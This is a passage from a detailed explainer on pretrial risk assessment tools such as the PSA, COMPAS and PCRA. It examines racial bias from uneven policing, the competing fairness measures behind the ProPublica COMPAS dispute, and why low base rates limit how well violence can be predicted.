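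The gap between black and white people persisted when the researchers changed how many missing offences they assigned to the sample and how closely those offences followed arrests. It grew when they exaggerated the difference in arrest rates. Multiplying black people's arrest rates by five doubled the gap on the new-arrest score to 14.2%. They did not test smaller differences because they reasoned that these would do no extra harm. This is a weakness in the analysis, since they applied national survey rates to a single county, and police in the 16 states studied earlier arrested black people less often than white people for each reported robbery or assault. For Hispanic people, matching on estimated offences barely changed the results, but those figures were unstable.

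Drug offences and drink-driving probably account for much of the gap. *Differential Enforcement and the Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues, 2022), an earlier presentation of the work, reports that black men over 30 were about 2.5 times as likely as white men of that age to be arrested for those offences. Such arrests can also affect the PSA's violence score, which adds a point for any pending charge and another for any conviction. Errors from drug enforcement can therefore affect a prediction of violence, even if arrests for violence are accurate.

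The 2022 presentation also compared people who had the same PSA new-arrest score. At low scores, black people were estimated to have committed fewer offences than white people. At high scores, the results were mixed and depended heavily on how closely the missing offences were assumed to follow arrests. The evidence of unfair scoring is therefore weakest for people with high scores, whom judges are most likely to detain.

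### The Surveillance Ceiling

Uneven policing may also make the flags less reliable. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, calls this effect the Surveillance Ceiling and derives it from a simple model of a points-based tool. In this model, the tool counts each person's yes-or-no risk markers, such as a prior conviction, a missed hearing or a pending charge, and flags anyone with at least a set number of them.

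The model compares a less policed group with a more policed one and makes three main assumptions. The same share of each group would commit a violent offence if released. Among those who would, markers are equally common in both groups. Among those who wouldn't, markers are more common in the more policed group, because its members have more contact with police.

Pollanen's numerical example has ten markers that are moderately correlated with each other. In each group, 3% of people will offend. Among those who won't, each marker is present for 15% of the less policed group and 35% of the more policed group. The table applies the resulting rates to 10,000 people in each group.

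| | Less policed | More policed |
|---|---|---|
| People who will offend | 300 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged | 187 | 187 |
| People who will not offend | 9,700 | 9,700 |
| Of these, flagged | 107 | 1,436 |
| Share of flags that are correct (PPV) | 64% | 11% |

The tool correctly flags the same number of future offenders in each group, but wrongly flags about thirteen times as many people in the more policed group. Changing the threshold does not remove this disadvantage. Pollanen proves that, under these assumptions, a flag is weaker evidence of future offending in the more policed group at every threshold.

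The theorem compares two groups and does not set a fixed limit for either, so "ceiling" is a strong word for this result. If the markers were independent, adding more of them would reduce false alarms in both groups, though faster in the less policed one, and the flag could eventually become reliable for everyone. The problem remains in practice because real records contain few markers, and many of those are correlated.

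The 64% figure also comes from an unrealistically good tool. In the less policed group, it flags future offenders at 57 times the rate of everyone else. According to Pollanen, the ratio for existing tools is between about 2 and 6, which means that at a 3% base rate, between 6% and 16% of flags are correct. If real tools perform worse for heavily policed groups, the difference must be much smaller than the one between 64% and 11%.

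### Whose records policing inflates

The most important assumption is that extra policing adds markers only to people who will not offend. Police who patrol a street more heavily also catch more of the people who do offend. In Frank's area, a 25% arrest rate produces more arrests per offence than a 10% rate, but it also makes the arrest count a more reliable guide to what each person has done. Extra policing can therefore make records more informative if it mainly solves crimes, though it makes them less informative if it mainly leads to stops and arrests of innocent people.

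Pollanen tests a milder version of the assumption by raising the rate at which future offenders in the more policed group have markers from 68% to 75%. The tool then catches about 72% of them, up from 62%, and the gap in correct flags narrows from about sixfold to fivefold. The test is mild because, among people who won't offend, markers are still more than twice as common in the more policed group as in the less policed one. With false alarms unchanged, only 17% of the tool's flags in the more policed group would be correct even if it caught every future offender there.

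Changing the threshold can sometimes remove the disadvantage that heavy policing creates. If heavy policing added exactly two markers to the record of everyone in one group, a court could require two more markers before flagging someone from that group, and the flag would be as reliable as in the other group. A disadvantage remains at every threshold only if policing inflates the records of people who won't offend more than the records of people who will. This seems plausible for drug possession or minor public-order arrests, and less so for solved robberies. However, using a separate threshold for each racial group would be legally difficult.

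Evidence from COMPAS is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues note that ProPublica found lower false negative rates for black defendants, meaning the tool flagged a larger share of those whom police later re-arrested. This conflicts with the assumption that the tool flags equal shares in both groups.

Pollanen checks the model against 4,743 cases from the same Florida data. Black defendants had on average 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants (3.54 against 1.96), but their false positive rate for violence was 2.9 times as high (14.2% against 4.9%). The model predicts that false positives rise faster than the average number of risk factors, but many other explanations would produce the same pattern. When a score's cut-off is far above the average, a small increase in everyone's count can put many more people above it, whether the increase comes from policing, past crime or age. Pollanen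 presents the check as an illustration, not as causal evidence about surveillance. The check also uses re-arrest as its outcome, so label bias may affect the false positive rates.

### How one decision enters the next score

Detention can add entries to a person's record that a later score will count. The man in the earlier example, who could not raise bail, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and got a 20-day sentence. If he had no other record, the conviction and sentence would raise his PSA new-arrest score from 1 to 3 at his next arrest. If he had been released and then fined, the score would have risen only to 2.

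The studies of randomly assigned judges support the claim that detention makes conviction more likely, and the PSA's rules add points for convictions. Neither shows how often the first score caused the detention. Zilka and colleagues cite research that found no change in Virginia's incarceration rates after judges adopted a risk tool. If scores alter few decisions, they will add few entries to later records.

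The evidence on policing is mainly about software that directs patrols. Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed in 2016 that such software, when trained on past arrests, reproduces earlier patterns of heavy policing, because officers record more crime where they spend more time. Bail tools don't direct patrols, but they can count the resulting arrests, first as pending charges and later as convictions. Pollanen leaves this process out of his model, and *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* concedes that such feedback effects are easy to list but hard to quantify.

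## Racial fairness measures and the part played by criminal history

The usual way to test a risk tool for racial bias is to compare how well its scores predict re-arrest for each group. Different reasonable methods of comparison can lead to opposite conclusions about the same scores, as a dispute over COMPAS showed in 2016.

### The COMPAS dispute

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the ProPublica story that began the dispute, opens with two arrests for petty theft in Broward County, Florida. An 18-year-old black woman and a friend had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter and tried to ride them. A 41-year-old white man had shoplifted tools. She had a record of juvenile misdemeanours, while he had served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS rated her risk 8 out of 10 and his 3. Two years later she had no new charges, and he was in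 prison for stealing electronics from a warehouse.

This comparison is a poor test of the effect of race, because the two people were also 23 years apart, and age predicted COMPAS scores better than any other factor ProPublica examined. The statistics behind the story are stronger evidence. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept only those from the pretrial stage, and matched the people to court records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as re-offending, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated any score above low as a prediction of re-arrest.

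| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |

Among people with no new arrest, 45% of black defendants (805 of 1,795) had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488). These false positive rates fell to 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants when ProPublica counted only high scores as a prediction of re-arrest. Among people whom police re-arrested, 48% of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28% of black defendants.

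Northpointe, the developer, replied that the tool predicted equally well for both races. The company compared defendants with similar scores because a judge sees the score and needs to know what it means. In ProPublica's own table, police re-arrested 63% of the black defendants with medium or high scores and 59% of the white ones. The scores also ranked defendants about equally well within each race. When one defendant was re-arrested and another of the same race was not, the first had the higher score about 62% of the time in both groups. Humerick (2020) concludes in *Reprogramming Fairness* that both sides' claims were true.

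ProPublica's data contain a mistake, though it does not remove the disagreement. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters required two full years of follow-up for people without a new arrest but not for people with one. The files therefore contain too many re-arrested people, which inflates the base rates and the share of flagged people who were re-arrested. The mistake does not affect the 45% and 23% figures because they use only people without a new arrest.

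### What each measure requires

A tool is **calibrated** across groups if, at every score, the same share of each group has the outcome the tool predicts. For example, if police re-arrest 40% of black defendants who score 6, they also re-arrest 40% of white defendants who score 6. When a tool states its scores as probabilities, a stricter version of calibration also requires those probabilities to be accurate, so that 40% of people with a 40% score have the outcome.

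**Predictive parity** requires a tool to have the same positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who are re-arrested, in each group. Calibration does not guarantee this, because a flag usually covers a range of scores. Suppose a tool flags people with medium and high scores, and in both groups police re-arrest 50% of those with medium scores and 70% of those with high scores. If half of the flagged black defendants but only a quarter of the flagged white defendants have high scores, the PPV is 60% for black defendants and 55% for white defendants.

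**Equal error rates**, which computer scientists often call equalized odds, require comparing groups among people with the same outcome instead of the same score. The tool must have the same false positive rate for each group, which is the share flagged among people who do not have the outcome, and the same true positive rate (TPR), which is the share flagged among people who do. People who have the outcome but are not flagged are false negatives.

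COMPAS came close to predictive parity by race but was far from equal error rates. It did not achieve predictive parity by sex. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women with high scores re-offended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men, so a judge who treated high scores the same for both sexes would overestimate the women's risk. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, mentions early studies of COMPAS and a federal tool that also found predictive bias by sex but not by race.

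### Why the measures conflict

The conflict follows from counting. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The tool flags a share TPR of those who have the outcome, so it makes N × p × TPR correct flags. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. With a PPV of 0.6, for example, there are two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the N × (1 − p) people who do not have the outcome gives the false positive rate (FPR):

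FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, only the first term differs, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 people, each with a PPV and TPR of 0.6.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who have the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged | 300 | 180 |
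| People who do not have the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Share of flags that are correct (PPV) | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

Chouldechova used this identity to explain the COMPAS dispute. In ProPublica's data, police re-arrested 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants. With the same PPV and TPR as black defendants, white defendants would have had a false positive rate of about 27%, still far below the black rate of 45%. Most of the gap therefore follows from the difference in base rates. The actual white rate was even lower, at 23%, because the tool flagged a much smaller share of re-arrested white defendants than of re-arrested black defendants.

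Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores instead of flags. Suppose a tool's scores are calibrated probabilities, so each group's average score equals its base rate, p. Let x be the average score of people who do not have the outcome and y the average score of people who do. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If two groups have different base rates, they can have the same x and y only when x is 0 and y is 1, which means the tool predicts perfectly.

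No real tool predicts perfectly, so some inequality must remain whenever base rates differ. Unequal false positive rates alone are therefore weak evidence of a defect in the formula. But the proofs cannot show that COMPAS was fair, because they hold whether one group commits more crime or police arrest its members more readily.

### Which measure matters for bail

When a judge reads a score, calibration matters more than equal error rates. If a 6 meant a 60% chance of re-arrest for one group and 40% for another, a judge who treated every 6 alike would detain some people at much lower risk than others. Equalizing the error rates can create the same problem. A court could lower the 40% error rate in the table above by setting a higher cut-off for the first group, but it would then release some people in that group while flagging lower-risk people in the second.

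A very bad tool can pass a calibration test. Suppose a tool gives everyone in one group a score of 50% and everyone in another a score of 30%, based only on group membership. The scores are perfectly calibrated if they match each group's actual rate of the predicted outcome. With a cut-off of 40%, the tool would flag everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

False positive rates can mislead in a different way, because they depend on whom police bring to jail. If police booked another 500 low-risk people from the first group, and the tool flagged none of them, its false positive rate would fall from 40% to 20%, even though the 200 people it had wrongly flagged would be no better off.

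Even so, false positives burden the first group more. Someone in that group who would not be arrested again has a 40% chance of being flagged, more than twice the chance in the second group. Chouldechova notes that this leads to disparate impact when courts treat high-risk people more strictly. The harm therefore depends on local policy as well as the tool, since a wrong flag that leads to three weeks in jail does far more harm than one that leads to a text-message reminder.

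U.S. law does not specify which of these measures to use. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a law's disproportionate impact on one race is relevant but does not by itself make the law unconstitutional. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) discuss the case in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* They find that court decisions also support individual fairness, the idea that the state should treat similar people alike, but that policies on risk tools rarely address it. Individual fairness is hard to apply to a risk tool because someone must decide who counts as similar, and people like Ellis and Frank can have the same number of arrests but very different conduct.

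### The gap between people with similar records

ProPublica also tested whether black defendants got higher scores than white defendants with similar histories. It used a logistic regression that adjusted for sex, age band, number of prior offences, level of the current charge, and whether police re-arrested the person within two years. It found that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

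That percentage is for a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later arrest. His chance of a medium or high score is about 18% if he is white and 26% if he is black, according to the published coefficients. The relative increase is smaller for people whose chance is already high.

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin and colleagues dispute ProPublica's finding. They tried to reconstruct parts of the secret COMPAS formula from public data and concluded that the scores do not vary linearly with age, although the developer had said they did. Once they subtracted a nonlinear age effect, the scores no longer necessarily depended on race. They say ProPublica went wrong by assuming the effect was linear.

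ProPublica's published model uses three age bands, which can cause a similar error. It treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age. If the black defendants in that band are younger on average, the regression will attribute some of the effect of age to race. This is a good reason to doubt the 45% figure, but it does not affect the gap in false positive rates, which ProPublica calculated without adjusting for anything.

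COMPAS does not take race as an input, so two people with identical inputs should get identical scores. Any racial gap that remains after an adjustment must come from inputs the analyst could not see or measured too crudely, or from mistakes in the scores. The public files lack most of the answers to the COMPAS questionnaire, and Rudin and colleagues' analysis suggests that COMPAS scores may often be miscalculated. With a public formula like the PSA's, anyone with the inputs could find the source of such a gap by recalculating the scores.

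### How much of the gap comes from criminal history

For *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016) had every input to the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which federal probation officers use to decide how closely to supervise people after a conviction. They matched 16,537 black people with the same number of white people by age, sex and type of offence. The black group's average score was 1.14 points higher on an 18-point scale.

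| Part of the PCRA | Average, black | Average, white | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal history | 4.74 | 4.00 | 66% |
| Employment and education | 1.15 | 0.84 | 28% |
| Social networks | 1.12 | 1.05 | 6% |
| Attitudes | 0.13 | 0.10 | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 0.22 | 0.25 | −3% |
| Total | 7.37 | 6.23 | 100% |

The number of prior arrests contributed more than any other item to the gap between black and white people, accounting for 0.32 of the 1.14 points, or more than a quarter. People with seven or more arrests get the maximum of three points for this item. Past violent offences accounted for another 0.15 points of the gap. Without the matching, the gap grew to 1.9 points, and the share from criminal history rose to 73%.

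The 66% figure would differ between tools. Criminal history supplies half of the PCRA's points, while the PSA uses only age, the current charge and the person's record. If two people are the same age and face the same charge, any difference between their PSA scores comes from their records.

### Why Skeem and Lowenkamp did not call it bias

Skeem and Lowenkamp took their definition of bias from the professional standards for educational and psychological tests. Under those standards, a test is biased if the same score predicts different outcomes for different groups. A difference in average scores does not by itself show bias, because it may reflect a real difference in what the test measures. They compare this to a bathroom scale, which is not biased just because women weigh less than men on average.

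The PCRA did well by this definition. Among people in the moderate-risk category, 49% of black people and 48% of white people had a new arrest, and 16% and 14%, respectively, had a new arrest for violence. Skeem and Lowenkamp treated the difference in average scores as a separate problem, which could produce a disparate impact depending on how officials used the scores. They regarded the fairness of that impact as a moral question. Lowenkamp worked for the federal court agency that developed the PCRA, so he had a professional interest in the tool, although he and Skeem reported the unfavourable figures in detail.

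They also rejected the law professor Bernard Harcourt's claim that "criminal history has become a proxy for race". They defined a proxy more narrowly, as something that predicts an outcome only because it is associated with a stronger predictor. By that definition, criminal history would be a proxy for race only if race predicted violent arrest better. But the correlation with later violent arrest was only 0.05 for race, compared with 0.21 for criminal history.

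Skeem and Lowenkamp called criminal history a mediator. Race was associated with a longer record, which was in turn associated with later violent arrests, and criminal history accounted for about 76% of the association between race and violent arrest. This figure describes the strength of the associations, and Skeem and Lowenkamp accept that it does not prove causation.

The main reply is that criminal records may already reflect unequal treatment. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, both before and after the assessment, criminal history will still pass the test for a mediator, and label bias can also make the scores look calibrated.

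Skeem and Lowenkamp anticipated this objection, which they call "bias predicting bias", and argued that their evidence rules it out. They noted that criminal history predicted violent arrest about equally well for both races. This is a weak answer, because the same could be true if both the records and the later arrests were biased. They also found that employment, substance abuse and the other non-record items improved the predictions. That shows the PCRA does more than match old arrests to new ones, but unemployment could make an arrest more likely for reasons other than crime.

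Their best evidence is that similar tools predict self-reported offences, including ones police may never have found out about. This is good evidence that the tools measure something about conduct, but it does not establish that three points for prior arrests represent the same past conduct for a black person and a white person, which is what the dispute over criminal history is about.

Using violent arrest as the main outcome also helps, because arrests for violence match victims' reports better than drug arrests match drug dealing. But the "prior arrests" item counts arrests of every kind, and the most common conviction in the study's sample was for a drug offence, so the inputs may still be inaccurate even though the outcome is fairly accurate.

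### The 2026 reanalysis of COMPAS

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai returned to the COMPAS data with methods meant to isolate the effect of race. They compared black people with everyone else in three ways:

- A weighting method gives more weight to people whose characteristics are rare in their group, until the two groups look alike. If black defendants are younger on average, for example, it gives young black defendants less weight. The gap in scores was 19%.
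- A matching method pairs similar people and discards those without a good match. Three versions of it gave gaps of 12%, 16% and 18%.
- A "causal forest" builds many decision trees that sort people into small groups with similar characteristics, then compares scores by race within each group. It gave a gap of 12%.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that race causes higher scores, with characteristics such as criminal history, socioeconomic status and location held equal. But the variables listed in their appendix do not include prior arrests, prior convictions or the current charge. They are mainly sex, year of birth, marital status, language, the agency involved, and the person's legal and custody status. If the analysis omitted criminal history, it could have treated people with very different records as alike, and the 12% to 19% would include the part of the gap that Skeem and Lowenkamp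 traced to criminal history.

Agreement between the three methods shows that the gap does not depend on one statistical technique. But none of them can adjust for a characteristic missing from the data, so all three estimates could be too high. The methods also adjust for the recommended level of supervision, which probably depends on the risk scores themselves. Adjusting for a result of the score can hide part of the gap, which could make the estimates too low.

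Adding criminal history to the analysis would help only if a record means the same thing for each race. Ellis and Frank, for example, would count as a perfect match. If black defendants more often live in heavily policed areas like Frank's, comparing people with equal arrest records will make a tool look fairer than it is. For robbery in the 16 states with lower arrest rates for black offenders, the same comparison could make a tool look less fair than it is.

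Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also trained an ordinary logistic regression on the data and found that it widened the disparity. Black people were 2.1 times as likely as others to be high risk in the original data, and 2.7 times as likely in the model's predictions. Some widening is normal when a model turns probabilities into yes-or-no predictions. If 60% of one group and 40% of another are high risk, and group is the model's only input, its most accurate prediction is "high" for everyone in the first group and "low" for everyone in the second. The test used a substitute for COMPAS, whose formula is secret, so it does not show that COMPAS itself widened the disparity.

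### Whether fairness costs accuracy

In their 2026 paper, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that fairness constraints need not make a model less accurate about crime. Fairness constraints are rules that a model's predictions must satisfy. One example is **demographic parity**, which requires the model to flag the same share of each group. They argue that if re-arrest exaggerates black people's offending, a constraint that corrects for no more than the exaggeration does not reduce public safety.

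That reasoning is sound, but it requires an estimate of the exaggeration in re-arrest data, which differs between crimes such as drug dealing and robbery. They suggest that their 12% to 19% gap may reflect the bias in arrests, and cite a study that found a gap of about 11% in how often courts held black and white defendants before trial. The similarity is weak evidence because one figure describes risk scores, the other describes detention, and neither compares arrests with crimes.

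Their test of demographic parity also shows how a model can satisfy a constraint without becoming more useful. The table uses their counts for 621 black people and 623 others. "Positive" means low risk, as it does in the paper's conclusion.

| | Original model | Model with demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| Black people rated high risk | 218 of 621 (35%) | 14 of 621 (2%) |
| Others rated high risk | 82 of 623 (13%) | 9 of 623 (1%) |
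| Re-arrested black people rated high risk | 155 of 262 (59%) | 12 of 262 (5%) |
| Re-arrested others rated high risk | 55 of 179 (31%) | 8 of 179 (4%) |

The constrained model treats the groups almost equally because it rates nearly everyone low risk. A judge would learn very little from it about who is likely to be arrested or commit a crime. Someone who thinks courts should release almost everybody might welcome this result, but courts could do that without a risk tool.

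A second test, which used equal error rates as the constraint, had a less extreme result. Accuracy in predicting re-arrest hardly changed, falling from 74.6% to 74.2% for black people and from 78.5% to 77.5% for others. The model wrongly rated 27 black people high risk, down from 96, but it also identified fewer of the black people whom police later re-arrested, 129 instead of 200. It had become more lenient, and its error rates were still unequal. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether this is an improvement, which depends on how a court weighs an unnecessary detention against a missed re-arrest.

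Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also make an argument that does not depend on arrest data being biased. They cite work by Emily Black and colleagues suggesting that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate models, some of which produce smaller racial gaps than others. A developer could look for a model with a smaller gap without losing accuracy in predicting re-arrest. Each tool would have to be tested to see how far this search can narrow the gap, and the incompatibility proofs still apply to whichever model the developer chooses.

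## What it means to predict violence accurately

A tool can have equal error rates for every group and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. This is normal when tools predict violence, because police arrest few released people for violent crimes. The measured rate of violence depends on which crimes researchers count as violent, whether they treat an arrest as enough evidence, and how long they follow people after release.

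### What counts as a violent outcome

The PSA's definition of a violent offence is fixed, but officials must apply it to their own state's criminal code. The Arizona Supreme Court (2020) adopted a statewide list that included two additional crimes, "unlawful mutilation" and "depositing explosives". In New Mexico, a single statute can cover violent and non-violent acts in different subsections. Under New Mexico Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Definitions* (2023), staff who cannot find the subsection in the court database use a default answer, so whether a charge counts as violent can depend on whether the database entry is complete.

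Severity makes a much bigger difference. In *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness?*, Moore, Ferguson and Guerin (2023) studied 15,134 felony defendants released before trial in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, between 2017 and 2021.

| New charge during release | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any crime | 2,746 | 18% |
| Violent felony or misdemeanour | 750 | 5% |
| Violent felony | 455 | 3% |
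| Violent felony of the first or second degree | 81 | 0.5% |

Any of the last three rows could reasonably be used to measure how often released defendants turn violent, and the largest of the three figures is nine times the smallest.

Moore and colleagues counted a new crime only if prosecutors filed a charge. Their figures would be higher if they had counted every arrest and lower if they had counted only convictions. They cite a Los Angeles study in which fewer than a third of pretrial re-arrests led to a new conviction, though some cases were still open when the study ended. In *Dangerous Defendants* (2018), the law professor Sandra Mayson accepts arrest for a serious violent crime as the best available measure, explaining that convictions miss too much and that arrests for "anything" mix murder with unpaid traffic fines.

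Different follow-up periods explain part of the widest gap in the published figures. Pollanen calculates a violent re-arrest rate of 17.3% from ProPublica's Broward County data, but gives 2% to 5% as the usual range for violent felony arrests before trial. The Broward figure uses a broader definition of violence and covers two years, while Mayson cites a median of 127 days from arrest to the end of the case for released defendants. The mistake Barenstein found in ProPublica's files may have raised the rate further. A flag tested against the Broward figure will look far more reliable than it would be at a bail hearing.

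### One flag, several measures

Suppose courts release 10,000 people, and police re-arrest 300 of them for violence before their cases end. A tool flags 40% of those 300 people and 10% of everyone else.

| | Violent re-arrest | No violent re-arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 970 | 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 180 | 8,730 | 8,910 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The tool flags 120 of the 300 people who will have a violent re-arrest, so its true positive rate, or **sensitivity**, is 40%. It also flags 970 of the 9,700 people who will not, a false positive rate of 10%. The **likelihood ratio** is the first rate divided by the second, or 4, which means the tool flags people who will have a violent re-arrest at four times the rate of people who will not. Of the 1,090 people flagged, 120 will have a violent re-arrest, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 11%.

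**AUC** measures how well a tool ranks people by risk. If one person is picked at random from the 300 and one from the 9,700, the tool flags only the first 36% of the time (0.4 × 0.9) and only the second 6% of the time (0.6 × 0.1). It treats both alike in the other 58% of pairs, and each of these ties counts as half. The AUC is therefore 0.36 + 0.58/2, or 0.65, which is close to what a Kentucky validation of the PSA reported for violence.

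Of the 1,090 people flagged, 970 had no violent re-arrest. Critics can correctly say that the flag is wrong about nine times in ten, and supporters that flagged people are over five times as likely as others to have a violent re-arrest (11% against 2%). The flag therefore carries some information about risk, but it gives a judge little basis for assuming that a particular defendant will be re-arrested for violence.

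Mayson puts "false" in quotation marks when discussing false positives because no single outcome can refute a statement about risk. If a report gives a defendant an 11% chance of violent re-arrest and no such arrest follows, that does not make the report wrong. But a judge who reads the label "high risk for violence" as a forecast that the defendant will be violent will usually be mistaken.

The next table applies the same flag, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate, to outcomes of different rarity.

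| Base rate | Violent re-arrest if flagged | Violent re-arrest if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 17.3% | 46% | 12.2% |
| 5% | 17% | 3.4% |
| 3% | 11% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 8% | 1.3% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 0.3% |

The AUC is 0.65 in every row. A validation study that reports only the AUC therefore leaves out how often the flag is correct, which is what a judge most needs to know.

These figures depend on the flag separating people equally well under every definition of violence, and it may not. A tool could be better at predicting robberies than shoving matches, or worse. Pollanen relies on the same assumption when he uses COMPAS's likelihood ratio of 4.3 in Broward County to project a PPV of 12% at a 3% base rate. His projection is a reasonable rough guide, but it can't replace testing the tool on pretrial violence.

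### The precision bound

Pollanen asks how strong a flag would have to be for half of its warnings to come true. The answer comes from rearranging the identity that Chouldechova used to explain the COMPAS dispute, with LR for the likelihood ratio:

PPV/(1 − PPV) = p/(1 − p) × LR

In the example, 3/97 × 4 is about 0.124, the same as 120 correct flags for 970 wrong ones.

If half the flags are correct, the left side equals 1, so the likelihood ratio must be (1 − p)/p. At a 3% base rate, that is 97/3, or about 32. Pollanen calls this barrier the Likelihood Ratio Wall. The table gives the ratio a tool needs for other targets.

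| Base rate | For a PPV of 25% | For a PPV of 50% | For a PPV of 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 57 |
| 3% | 10.8 | 32.3 | 97 |
| 2% | 16.3 | 49 | 147 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 297 |

Pollanen estimates that existing tools reach about 2 to 6. To get from 4 to 32 while still finding 40% of the people with a violent re-arrest, the tool in the example would have to cut its wrong flags from 970 to 120.

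The formula is certain, but the claim that tools fall this far short is empirical, resting on the Broward data and on published AUCs, from which Pollanen infers low likelihood ratios. A tool's likelihood ratio also isn't fixed, since a stricter cut-off usually raises it. With a very strict cut-off, the tool might flag only 20 people, 10 of whom have a violent re-arrest. That would meet the 50% target but miss 290 of the 300 people with a violent re-arrest. Pollanen accepts that a high PPV is possible this way but argues that such a flag would be of little use.

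The base rates come only from people judges released, and the people they detained may be more dangerous. Pollanen replies that even doubling the base rate to 6% would leave the required ratio at about 16.

Recalibration cannot solve the problem. It adjusts a tool's stated probabilities to match what happens, for example by changing "40% risk" to "11% risk" for a group in which 11% of people have a violent re-arrest. If the adjustment keeps everyone in the same order, the same people remain above any given cut-off. The tool still makes 120 correct flags and 970 wrong ones, so its likelihood ratio is still 4. Recalibration is worth doing because it gives the judge an accurate probability. Raising that probability specifically for the people who will have a violent re-arrest takes new information about them, and Pollanen opposes collecting more intrusive data to get it.

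### Number needed to detain

Pollanen also converts PPV into a **number needed to detain**, which is 1 divided by the PPV. In the example, this is 1,090 ÷ 120, or about nine detentions for each violent offence prevented. The measure is adapted from medicine's number needed to treat, which is how many patients doctors must treat for one to benefit. Nine is within the range of 3 to 100 that Pollanen gives for effective treatments, but patients can refuse a drug and they accept its side effects for their own benefit, whereas a detained person bears the harms of detention for the benefit of others.

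The formula assumes that detention prevents exactly the offence for which police would have arrested the person. Pollanen includes this assumption in the definition but omits it from the warning label he proposes for risk reports. The label would give judges the figure of nine as fact.

Detention could easily prevent fewer than all 120 violent re-arrests. If they would have been spaced evenly over six months and judges hold each flagged person for one month, detention prevents only 20 of them, and the number needed to detain rises to about 55. Someone else may also commit a crime that the detained person would have committed. Moore and colleagues cite research that detention makes people more likely to offend later, which would cancel some of the benefit.

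Detention could also prevent more violence than arrests indicate, because most violent crimes do not lead to an arrest. The national figures discussed earlier imply roughly one arrest for every five assaults. If that held for the flagged group, its 120 arrests would correspond to about 600 assaults, and every two detentions would prevent one assault. This calculation is crude, because nobody knows whether flagged people commit as large a share of undetected violence as of the violence that leads to arrest. Most of those assaults would also be minor. Still, critics who rely on the figure of nine cannot treat it as a minimum while also arguing that arrests are a poor measure of crime.

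### Whether a low PPV rules out detention

In June 2019, researchers in statistics, law, sociology and other fields wrote to an Illinois Supreme Court commission that was reviewing bail practices. Barabas, Benjamin and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* that the flaws in these tools had no technical fix, and they urged other reforms. The Berkman Klein Center (2019) counted 27 signers, including two of its own directors.

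According to the letter, 92% of the people flagged for violence in the data used to build the PSA had no violent arrest, and neither did 98% of those without a flag. The signers argued that a tool built for maximum accuracy would predict that nobody will be violent. This is true in the 10,000-person example, where that prediction is right 97% of the time and the flag 88.5% of the time. But overall accuracy counts a missed stabbing and an unnecessary flag as equally bad. Few people would agree, so the flag's lower accuracy is a weak objection to it.

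The letter also claimed that tools are "unable to distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's", because predictions for individuals have very wide ranges that overlap. But in its own example, 8% of flagged people had a violent arrest, compared with 2% of unflagged people, and the groups were too large for chance alone to explain the difference. The claim is more convincing for people near the cut-off, because Stanford's factsheet shows almost the same rates just above and just below it. A group's average also cannot show which of its members are unusually dangerous.

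The letter's warning about labels is more convincing. The signers cite an experiment on a different kind of case, the commitment of sexual offenders, in which participants' estimates of how often people labelled "moderate-high" risk reoffend were more than double the true rate. A judge who makes the same mistake with a violence flag could detain someone because of a danger that the data do not support.

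A low PPV rules out detention only if the law, or morality, requires that the person will probably commit the crime. A legal standard of proof doesn't settle whether this is required, because it is about how sure the judge must be of a fact, and that fact may itself be a risk. A judge could have "clear and convincing" evidence that someone's chance of committing a violent crime is 11%. Whether that chance is high enough to justify jail is a separate question, as Mayson points out. Pollanen cites a survey in which federal judges put "clear and convincing" evidence at about 75% certainty on average, far above 11%, but presents the percentages only as an analogy.

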